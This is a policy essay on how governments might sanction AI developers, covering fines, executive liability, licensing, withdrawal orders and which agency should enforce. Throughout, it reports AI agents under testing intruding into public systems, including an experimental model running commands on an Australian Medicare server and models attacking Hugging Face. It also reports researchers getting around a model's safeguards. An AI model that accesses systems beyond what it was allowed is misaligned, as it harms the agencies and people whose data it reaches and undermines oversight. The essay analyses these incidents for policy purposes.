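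European privacy law has provided a large but ambiguous test of whether fines deter. Authorities issued about €7.1 billion in fines under the GDPR between May 2018 and January 2026, including €1.2 billion in 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual survey. In the largest case, Ireland's regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The fine was about 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year.

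These totals show that regulators can impose large fines, but not how companies would have behaved without them. In the same survey, reported data breaches rose to more than 400 a day, which may mean that security got worse, attackers became more active, or companies became more willing to report. Meta has received several heavy GDPR fines, but most of them concerned practices that began before the first one, so they are weak evidence about whether that fine deterred the company.

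### Whether AI companies are too rich to fine

Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who criticised OpenAI's security, told the Guardian that "these companies are incredibly wealthy, and it's almost impossible to fine them enough", as Bot Mutiny reported. He wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

On the simplest theory, a company's wealth should not affect whether a fine deters it. Rich or poor, a company that saves $1 million by risking an expected fine of $2 million loses money on average. Becker argued that fines should depend on the harm and not on the offender's income, and that they fail mainly when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay. That is a bigger problem with a bankrupt start-up than with OpenAI. Bentham, by contrast, thought a fine should take a fixed share of the offender's fortune.

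Walsh is right about many past fines. In 2022, for example, an Australian court ordered Google to pay A$60 million for misleading people about how it collected location data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in that much about every 80 minutes that year. The board may never hear about a fine that small. But the fine was small because of how the law and the court set it, and legislators can change how fines are set.

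A fine based on turnover is a better test of Walsh's claim. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the European maximum would be about $390 million. If the chance of paying it were one in four, the fine would outweigh a gain of up to $97 million, which is probably more than enough to make a developer pay for log monitoring or stored web pages. If the chance were 1%, it would outweigh a gain of only up to $3.9 million. And a company that skipped safeguards to release a product worth $1 billion a month one month earlier would still come out ahead, even if it were sure to be fined $390 million. Walsh's claim is therefore too sweeping for routine precautions, but it may be correct for decisions about when to release or train a leading model.

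Investors and customers might also punish a company that is fined. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. They estimated that the companies' reputational losses, measured by lost share value, were more than seven times the total of their legal penalties. On that evidence, a modest fine could have a large effect just by making public what the company had done.

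The effect seems to depend on who the victims are. In a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies lost about as much share value as they paid in legal penalties, with little sign of further damage to reputation. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found a similar pattern in Britain in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). Share value fell by almost nine times the fine on average when a company had wronged its own customers or investors, but did not fall when it had harmed outsiders.

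When traders learn that a company cheats its customers, they expect those customers to leave. People who live beside a polluted river are usually not customers of the polluter, and a statistics office whose portal an AI agent has entered is usually not a customer of the developer. This suggests that AI companies would lose little market value over intrusions into public systems, so most of the deterrence has to come from the legal penalty. But governments do buy AI services, and businesses may hesitate to connect their own files to an agent that breaks into other people's servers. An intrusion that made customers fear for their own data would probably hurt a developer much more than one that embarrassed a foreign agency.

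Even a record fine may not lower a company's share price. When news broke in July 2019 that Facebook would pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, over privacy violations, its shares rose by almost 2%. The rise does not prove that the fine cost Facebook nothing, because investors had expected a settlement and the company had already set aside $3 billion. Investors may have been relieved that the terms left the business largely intact.

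### Fines that deter too much or fall on the wrong people

Heavy fines can also discourage behaviour that the public wants. A developer that feared a 3% fine for any mistake could block its agents from every government website. Citizens and researchers would then lose a convenient way to find official statistics. The risk is greatest when companies do not know what the rule requires. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who might wrongly be found at fault tend to take excessive precautions.

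Wrong decisions also weaken deterrence. Suppose the regulator wrongly clears 20% of the guilty companies it investigates and wrongly fines 10% of the innocent ones. An investigated company then has an 80% chance of a fine if it broke the rule and a 10% chance if it didn't, so breaking the rule raises its expected fine by only 70% of the intended amount. In the invented case, the deterrent falls from $2 million to $1.4 million. Fining a developer on evidence as thin as that in the case of the Canadian archive would therefore be a mistake even if deterrence were the only goal.

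Fining only careless companies avoids much of this fear. But a developer that meets the standard then pays nothing for the harm its agents still do, so it has no reason to run fewer of them. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about careful drivers, who may still drive too many miles. With billions of training and evaluation runs, even a small rate of accidents among careful developers could burden public agencies. Making developers pay for repairs regardless of fault, and fining them only for carelessness, would deal with both problems.

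Critics also object that a fine on a company falls on its customers and shareholders, few of whom had any say in what it did. Customers are partly protected from a single fine for past conduct, because it does not change the cost of serving the next customer, and a company that could earn more by raising its prices would already have done so. If fines become a regular cost of running risky agents, prices will probably rise. That is partly the intention, since prices will then reflect the harm and safer competitors will gain an advantage.

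Shareholders have a weaker complaint, because they would have kept the profit if the company had escaped the fine. They also appoint the board, which can dismiss managers and cut their pay. This check works less well if the founders control the votes, or if the managers responsible left with their bonuses before the fine was imposed.

### Making executives answer

Several commentators want penalties to fall on executives personally. Tsetis (2026) argues in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that executives should face legal consequences if they knowingly put the public at risk. The economist Dean Baker (2026) goes further in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*. He wants companies and their managers to face the possibility of "massive fines, criminal prosecution and jail time", partly because he does not trust the current US administration to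 regulate AI well.

Economic theory supports imprisoning managers in limited circumstances. Prison costs the public money and a fine does not, so Polinsky and Shavell would normally use fines first. But a company can discipline its managers only through their jobs and pay, and managers can do far more damage than they could ever repay. The threat of prison may therefore be useful even if the company can afford the fine. Prison is also a penalty the company cannot reimburse.

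If causing an AI intrusion were an offence, prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving knowledge against executives as against companies. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, a company may have to name a senior manager responsible for answering the regulator's request for information. If the company fails to comply, that manager can be prosecuted for not taking reasonable steps to prevent the failure. An AI law could require a named executive to sign each incident report. Prosecutors would then have to show only that the executive knew the report was false or deliberately withheld it, not that he or she foresaw what an agent would do.

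A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, over a data breach the company had hidden, and he received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. His conviction alarmed many security officers, and some feared being blamed for decisions their superiors had shared in. A law that named only the head of security would encourage companies to choose a scapegoat, so the signature should come from someone with the authority to stop a training run and pay for better controls.

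Docking executives' pay and disqualifying them are less drastic options. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime requires banks to name the executives responsible for each part of the business and to hold back part of their bonuses for several years. Executives who fail in their duties can lose some of that money, and regulators can bar them from senior posts in the industry. A similar regime for AI companies could penalize a manager who repeatedly ignored warnings about agents, even if prosecutors could not prove the manager's state of mind. Losing a bonus would matter less to a founder whose wealth is mostly in shares, and an Australian ban would not stop an executive from keeping a job in San Francisco.

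## Licences and orders to withdraw a model

Even the largest European fine might not outweigh the gain from releasing a very valuable model a month early. A regulator that wants to influence that decision needs some power over the activity itself. It can require a licence beforehand or, once it has found a problem, order the company to withdraw or correct the model.

### How a licence works

Airlines are a useful example because Anthropic proposed a similar system for AI in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, describes the plan as FAA-style testing, with a government power to block or reverse releases that fail. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, would not let the evaluator block a release.

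Legislators first choose which activity needs a licence and the threshold at which the requirement applies. An American airline needs an FAA operating certificate to carry paying passengers, but the owner of a small plane does not need one to take friends flying. The threshold for AI could be the computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance, although better methods may later produce an equally capable model with less. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger, but they cannot be run until the model exists.

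Suppose a country required a licence to run AI agents on the open internet. A company applying for one would explain how it confines its agents, what it logs, who watches the alerts and how quickly staff can stop a run. The regulator could check this by giving an agent a question whose answer is behind a login on a dummy website, and seeing whether the company's controls catch an attempt to get in.

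The licence comes with conditions. The company might have to keep logs for a year, report intrusions within a day and ask before running a model with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Inspectors check that the company meets these conditions. If it doesn't, the regulator can suspend the licence until the company fixes the fault, or revoke it for serious or repeated breaches.

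The company can appeal. When the FAA suspends a certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60.

A licence also moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. To impose a fine, a regulator must show that the company broke a rule, using evidence that the company mostly holds. A company applying for a licence must itself provide the evidence that it meets the requirements.

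### Orders that come after a problem

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request under Article 93 of the AI Act that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks the Act's 3% fine. A request to reduce a risk is allowed only if the Commission's evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission makes a request. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

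This approach leaves alone companies that cause no trouble, and no model has to wait for approval. However, the Commission's strongest measure can only be used on a model that is on the market, and the model in the Medicare case had not been released. A request to reduce the risk would have suited that case better, though the Act may not cover unreleased models.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an American equivalent, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). They introduced the bill days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Large AI companies would have to be able to cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut a model down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps,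 in proportion to the danger. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day, more than half of OpenAI's average daily revenue in 2025.

The bill's appeal process resembles the one in aviation but protects companies less. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The request would go to the Secretary who made the order, and would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

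The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that both the attack and the Medicare entry happened during such testing. The exclusion makes sense for experiments that stay inside a laboratory, but Congress could drop it for tests that reach somebody else's computer.

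### Where to place the control

Anyone designing a licence has to decide which stage of a model's life needs permission.

| Activity that needs a licence | What the regulator examines | Would it have covered the Medicare agent? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model above a threshold | Plans for security, testing and containment | Yes, if the conditions covered internet access during training | The regulator must judge a model that does not exist yet |
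| Internal deployment | Controls on how staff and automated systems use the model | Yes | Outsiders cannot see the activity without inspectors or logs |
| Public release | Test results for the finished model | No | Harm can happen before the company applies |
| Running agents on the open internet | Confinement, monitoring and logs | Yes | Many ordinary businesses run such agents |

Most proposals have concentrated on release, because that is when the public first gets access to a model. Checking at release is a sensible way to find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, but a poor way to detect intrusions by a model that the company never plans to release.

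A training licence would apply early enough, and it suits people who worry mainly about how fast AI is advancing. For example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses controlling when developers build models above a given level of capability. But if the fault lay in one part of a training programme, requiring permission for the whole programme to protect a statistics portal would be excessive.

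Controls on internal deployment would address the problem more directly. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that before the next major incident there should be greater visibility into internal deployments and well-defined government powers to respond. Licensing would be one way to get that visibility, because it normally includes inspection.

A licence for running agents on the open internet is probably the best fit for this kind of harm. It would need a high threshold so that a shop renting an agent to reorder stock wouldn't have to apply. The rules could follow radio regulation, where anyone can use a Wi-Fi router that meets the technical standards but a broadcaster needs its own licence. Most businesses could run commercial agents under standard conditions, and only companies running experimental models or very large numbers of agents would need individual permission.

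Australia has no frontier developer, so an Australian training licence would apply to almost nobody. Australia could instead require a licence from any company whose AI agents contact Australian computers. If a foreign company ignored the requirement, the government's main practical threat would be to stop it from selling to Australians.

### The American export-control episode

The nearest thing to an AI licence so far came from the Trump administration, which had ruled out licensing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models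 qualified, using classified tests of their ability to attack computers. Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorised mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), a policy analyst traces the order to security researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it.

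At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, which required it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. As far as the company could tell, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said the technique had produced what more or less amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused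 either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. There was no established, independent process for deciding between them, which is Rasser's main complaint.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The department had used an "is informed" letter, which allows it to require a single company to get a licence for a particular export without consulting the public. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export rules cover the "release" of technology, such as handing over source code, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's code or weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the model's reply as a release. The letter also applied to foreigners of every nationality,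 although the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China.

Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible. He also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered such access. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

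Commerce then relaxed the order in stages. It first let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to DW's report on the Commerce Secretary's letter, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

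OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it, and only participating companies may read it, according to the AI Now Institute.

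Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in practice. He made the argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and again in October in Lawfare, an online legal publication (*The Many Open Questions*, Conner, 2026). He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a company that has just watched a rival lose two models will not treat a government request as optional. It is natural to infer that OpenAI complied out of fear, but this remains an inference.

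Conner is right about the effect, but the companies did not get the protections that a licensing law usually gives an applicant, such as a published threshold, written reasons and a clear route of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the fact.

The Medicare entry happened in the first week of the shutdown. The American government was keeping a released model from the public over a disputed flaw while another company's unreleased model was running commands on an Australian government server. The voluntary framework would not have helped, because it covers models that a developer is preparing to release.

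### The case for licensing

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that models spread quickly. A regulator that waits for harm may therefore act too late. They considered licences for frontier models, alongside safety standards and duties to register and report.

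The economist Steven Shavell gave a more general test in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Rules set in advance work better than liability after the event when a company could not pay for the harm it might do or would probably escape being held responsible, but liability works better when the company understands the risk much better than the regulator does. Both considerations apply to AI agents, since intrusions are hard to detect and developers know far more than officials. This supports licence conditions that an inspector can easily check, such as whether logs exist and whether a gateway blocks unapproved sites, more than it supports asking officials to judge whether a model is safe in general.

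In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed also letting the government block risky training. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

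The November plan would have had a better chance of catching the Medicare agent. Evaluators working inside OpenAI might have asked why a research model with reduced safeguards had live access to the internet, but they might not have had grounds to stop it. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* allows blocking only for models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", and reading files on a statistics server falls far short of that.

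### Objections and replies

Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Licensing can encourage capture by keeping competitors out. If an application cost $5 million, it would take 0.04% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue but half the money of a start-up with $10 million in the bank. Anthropic would be among the few companies that could easily comply.

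That interest is a good reason to examine Amodei's proposal closely, but it does not show that the proposal is wrong. A high threshold would solve most of the problem for start-ups. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power. But the revenue test, like fines based on turnover, misses laboratories that have sold little so far. A licence would work better with the computing test alone.

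Rasser sees the risk of capture as a reason to create a review agency. In June, he says, a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown with no independent check or public record, which he regards as capture. He wants the agency to be created by statute, with fixed terms for its leaders, published findings, conflict-of-interest rules and powers that expire on a set date unless Congress renews them. His argument is convincing about June, but a permanent agency would have years to grow close to the companies it licensed. The expiry date is probably his most useful safeguard, because the agency would have to justify itself again.

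Another objection is that a government can abuse its power to approve models. A frontier developer earns nothing from a new model until it can release it, so an administration that controls release can demand concessions unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points to China, where a registration process for AI products turned into a government veto over their output. The Center for American Progress says that, under secret rules, US officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily find out if it did.

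Published criteria would remove some of this discretion. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed attack tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Requiring written reasons and allowing appeals to a court would help limit discretion in individual decisions. Officials would also have less to bargain over if a licence covered only how a company confines its agents, rather than what a model may say.

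Open-weight models are the hardest case, because their developers publish the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that the developer loses control once the weights are published, so a withdrawal order would not retrieve any copies. A licence would have to come before publication. That may be difficult in the United States, because recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models, according to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. It is also unclear whether weights count as protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building the protections for speech into any licence either way.

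An American or Australian licence would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights. If licensed models are released slowly or might be withdrawn, customers may move to unlicensed ones. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* raises the same risk about export controls. Supporters of licensing have no complete answer. They can say that a small operator with a downloaded model does not run billions of tests, and that a licence would still cover the companies that do. They could also propose licensing the operator of an agent instead of the model's developer, which works for an identifiable business but not for an anonymous criminal.

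### The cost of switching a model off

When a government withdraws a widely used AI model, every customer loses it at once, including those who did nothing wrong. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were using Fable. Legion told the court that losing the model was making its business less viable. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but according to the think tank CEPA, it also hurt people who were using the models to defend computers.

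The harm in June was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Customers could switch to an older model, although the results would be somewhat worse and switching would take some staff time. An order against all of a company's models would be much more disruptive, especially for a hospital that had built one into its records system or used one to watch for intruders.

Governments are adding to this dependence. Executive Order 14409 also told the federal cyber agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. An official who later wanted to suspend one of those models would have to consider the effect on the hospitals using it, and possibly on the official's own department.

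Some of the disruption from withdrawing a model is avoidable. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether operations that depend on the model could move to a backup or an earlier version. A licence could go further by requiring developers to keep an older version ready and test switching to it once a year, much as banks rehearse for a computer failure. A regulator could also give customers a few days' notice when the danger is not immediate, or let essential services keep using the model under closer supervision.

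None of this would have been a problem in the Medicare case, because no customer relied on the experimental model. Halting its training might have delayed OpenAI's research, but the burden would have fallen on the company that caused the trouble. A regulator's most disruptive power therefore does fairly little collateral harm when used against an internal model.

### Narrower orders

A regulator rarely needs to withdraw a whole model. Rasser proposes remedies that get stricter as the risk grows. If a model's safeguards had a narrow gap, the agency would require a repair and monitoring. If the model gave attackers moderate help, the company would have to limit who could use it and keep fuller logs. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. The order would follow a 72-hour review and lapse unless the agency issued written findings within 30 days.

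The obvious order for an agent that intrudes on other people's computers is to cut off its internet access. OpenAI switched to stored web pages voluntarily. Under an order, the switch would have been compulsory, an inspector could have confirmed it, and OpenAI would have needed permission to reverse it.

An order that lets a company's agents contact only an approved list of sites would be safer than one that blocks them from government websites. Blocking would not have stopped many of the 2026 incidents, because the company's own network would have recorded only a visit to a relay service. The approved list would exclude any service that fetches other pages on request. The company would also have to send all traffic through a gateway that the agent cannot alter, and keep the gateway's records for inspectors.

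Stored pages and approved lists make research less realistic. A model that has been run only on saved copies may behave differently when it is first used on the live web, and its developer would find that out later, perhaps after customers had started using it. A regulator could reduce this risk by allowing short sessions on the open internet, supervised by a person who can stop the run.

Commercial agents are harder to deal with because customers pay for them to use the internet. Cutting them all off from it would be nearly as disruptive as withdrawing the model. If one customer's instructions caused the problem, the regulator can order the developer to suspend that account. If the model caused it, the regulator could order the developer to disable the ability involved, such as running code against outside servers, and leave ordinary browsing alone.

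## Which public body should hold the power to sanction

The power to issue fines, licences and withdrawal orders could go to the public body that runs the breached system, a national statistics office, a general regulator such as a privacy or consumer authority, a dedicated AI regulator, or prosecutors working through the criminal courts.

In some countries, a regulator with the power to sanction cannot always impose penalties on its own. Australian regulators normally have to ask a court to impose a civil penalty. The US Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the securities regulator could not seek penalties for fraud before its own in-house judges, because the accused has a right to a jury. Britain's privacy regulator can fine a company directly, though the company can appeal to a tribunal. Where a court decides the penalty, the regulator's power lies in choosing whom to investigate,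 what evidence to demand and what penalty to request.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the harm | Technical skill | Impartiality | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured agency | Best on its own losses | Varies widely | Poor | Fast once it notices | Its own systems |
| National statistics office | Good on confidentiality and public trust | Strong on data, weak on AI agents | Poor if it was the victim | Slow, because it has no suitable investigators | Official statistics |
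| General regulator | Needs the agency's help | Has investigators but few AI specialists | Good | Can start now, may take years | Most companies, but only for breaches of its own law |
| Dedicated AI regulator | Needs the agency's help, but can compare cases | Potentially the best | Good unless the industry captures it | Fast once it exists | The developers its statute names |
| Prosecutors and courts | Depends on the police investigation | Relies on expert witnesses | Best | Slowest | Wide in law, narrow in practice |

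Prosecutors have the least stake in the dispute, but they usually have to prove what the company knew, and OpenAI will face no criminal penalty over the Medicare portal. The injured agency, by contrast, knows what it lost and has a strong reason to act, but a company might therefore doubt that the agency would give it a fair hearing.

### What statistics offices can already punish

Statistics offices have long had coercive powers. They can require people and businesses to answer surveys, and the law punishes staff who reveal the answers.

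| Law | Refusing to answer | Breaching confidentiality | Whom the confidentiality offence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Census and Statistics Act 1905 | A fine for each day of refusal, A$330 at the 2025 rate | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Current and former staff |
| US, Title 13 (the Census Bureau's statute) | Up to $100 for an individual and $500 for a company, though general sentencing law may allow more | Up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine | Staff and others sworn to secrecy |
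| US, CIPSEA (confidentiality across federal statistical agencies) | No duty to answer | Up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine | Officials, and outsiders who work for an agency under a written agreement |
| UK, Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 | A criminal fine for businesses that ignore a notice | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Staff, and anyone who received the information from the statistics authority, directly or indirectly |
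| Canada, Statistics Act | Up to C$500 | Up to six months in prison, a fine of C$1,000, or both | People who have taken the office's oath |

The offices do not impose these penalties themselves. In Australia, for example, the Bureau of Statistics refers persistent refusals to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, who decides whether to prosecute.

None of these laws was meant for an outside software developer. They require people to fill in official forms, and require those who have taken an oath to keep data secret. Neither duty applies to a company whose AI agent breaks into a server. CIPSEA uses the word "agent" for an outsider who agrees to handle confidential data, which could include a software contractor the office had hired, but not an AI agent that got in without permission.

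The British Act comes closest, because it covers people who receive confidential information indirectly. A prosecutor might argue that a developer whose agent copied business returns had "received" them. But the offence is disclosure, so a company that took the returns and didn't disclose them would probably not have committed it.

A statistics office's power to compel answers would not help with an investigation either. The Australian Bureau of Statistics could require AI companies to answer a survey about cyber incidents, but if a company admitted to an intrusion, secrecy rules would prevent the Bureau from telling the police. American law likewise bars the Census Bureau from using survey answers for anything except statistics. Parliament or Congress would therefore have to give the office a new power, with separate staff and files, and its existing powers would be of little use.

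### The argument for letting the victim punish

The argument for letting harmed agencies and statistics offices impose sanctions is that they know the harm best. An agency can tell which files matter, what the repairs cost and whether the public has become less willing to give it information. But it may know much less about the intrusion itself. Services Australia did not know about the Medicare intrusion for about 12 weeks, and OpenAI held the logs that would show what its agent did.

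The next premise is that other enforcers may not act. A national regulator with thousands of complaints might never get to a few hundred strange requests on an archive's search page. By late September, no authority had sanctioned OpenAI over a successful intrusion the company had admitted. This premise is probably the best in the argument, but it only shows that someone should be required to examine the case.

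Statistics offices can already compel companies to answer surveys, and supporters can argue that a power to punish intruders would be a modest extension. The comparison is weak because a refusal to answer is easy to prove, since the office only has to show that the form did not come back. An intrusion case requires somebody to trace requests through relay services, read a model's logs and judge whether the company's controls were reasonable, and no statistics office employs people for that.

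The argument also depends on the threat of sanctions deterring developers from letting agents practise on official websites. More enforcers could raise the chance that a developer is fined, which matters more than the size of the fine, but only if those enforcers can prove their cases. Developers could safely ignore an archive with two cyber staff, even if it had the legal power to sanction them.

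Courts could correct an agency's mistakes, but a company would have paid for lawyers and suffered bad publicity before a judge looked at the evidence. A frontier developer can bear that more easily than a small start-up whose agent sent an archive too many requests.

Together, the premises support giving the victim a formal part in the process, but they do not show that the victim should decide who is guilty or how much they pay.

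### No one should judge their own case

An agency that fined AI companies and spent the money on its own computers would have a conflict of interest. The same conflict came up in an English court in 1610, in the case of Thomas Bonham, a doctor whom the College of Physicians had fined and jailed for practising in London without its licence. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the College had acted as judge in its own case, and noted that it kept half of the fines.

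The principle has exceptions. Tax offices impose penalties on people who underpay them, and few lawyers think that improper, because the taxpayer can appeal to an independent tribunal. Supporters of agency powers could reasonably ask for the same arrangement. But appeals work only if people can use them, and Services Australia's history shows what can happen when appeals fail. Under the Robodebt scheme, its predecessor department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 welfare recipients, mostly by averaging their annual income and leaving them to disprove the resulting debt. OpenAI could defend itself much better than those recipients could, but Robodebt is still a good reason not to let the same agency allege a wrong, calculate the sum and collect it.

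An injured agency may also have failings to hide. In 2016 the Australian Bureau of Statistics took its census website offline for almost two days and publicly blamed foreign attackers. An independent review by Alastair MacGibbon, the Prime Minister's cyber security adviser, found that the attacks had been small and predictable and that the Bureau and its contractor, IBM, had prepared badly. If the Bureau had punished the attackers itself, it would have been punishing them for damage that was partly its own fault.

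Services Australia has similar reasons to prefer an explanation that blames a rogue agent. The 2024 audit of how it manages cyber incidents also found that it was not well placed to keep its services running or recover after a major breach, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. A later audit of its privacy practices by the national auditor, ANAO, found that it missed 12 of its 21 targets for 2024–25.

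The agency is also slow to report its own breaches. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25 it sent the privacy regulator 165 breach reports, 117 of them 50 days or more after it learned of the incident, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's delay of at least 29 days was bad, but shorter. With this record, the agency would have trouble explaining to a court why OpenAI deserved a heavy penalty for its delay.

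The agency's carelessness does not excuse the intrusion, but it affects how much of the loss the developer should pay for, so someone other than the agency has to examine both sides. Australia already has a suitable body, the Cyber Incident Review Board. The Cyber Security Act, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), set up the Board, guaranteed its independence and gave it the power to require information. The Board reviews incidents without assigning blame and cannot punish anyone, but its report could give a regulator and a court a neutral account of what went wrong at the agency and the developer.

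### Neutrality and public trust

For a statistics office, the bigger risk of having a power to punish could be losing its reputation for neutrality. The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, require impartiality and state that individual data must be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". They do not expressly forbid an office to fine an intruder, but there is a practical difficulty. AI companies answer the office's surveys about revenue, staff and research spending, and a company that expected the office to investigate it soon might answer less frankly. The office could not easily prove to outsiders that its investigators never saw the replies.

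A statistics office can cause a backlash even when it uses its existing powers lawfully. In 2018 Statistics Canada planned to make banks hand over the transaction records of about 500,000 people. It wanted the records only for statistics, but public anger and a privacy investigation led it to suspend the plan. In 2013 a Toronto court acquitted Audrey Tobias, an 89-year-old peace activist who had refused to complete the census because the office used software from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The case did not help the office's reputation, and it suggests that some respondents care which technology companies the office deals with.

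Political interference is another risk. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. If the head of a statistics office could also fine some of the country's richest companies, both governments and companies would have another reason to want a friendly appointee.

Households may well trust a statistics office more if they see it defend their data, as supporters of giving it the power to sanction might argue. The office can do that without choosing the penalty, by reporting the intrusion promptly, telling respondents what happened and giving evidence in court.

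### Too many rule-makers

The Australian federal government has roughly 190 agencies and companies, and the states have many more. OpenAI's September statement concerned two federal bodies and two state ones. If each could write its own rule on AI agents, the company might have faced four definitions of unauthorised access and four investigations of what may have been a single fault in its training. A single regulator can treat related incidents as one case and set one penalty for all the conduct.

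The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators in Britain deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, which leaves gaps where injured people get no redress. Adding enforcers would not necessarily close these gaps, since each might assume another was handling the case.

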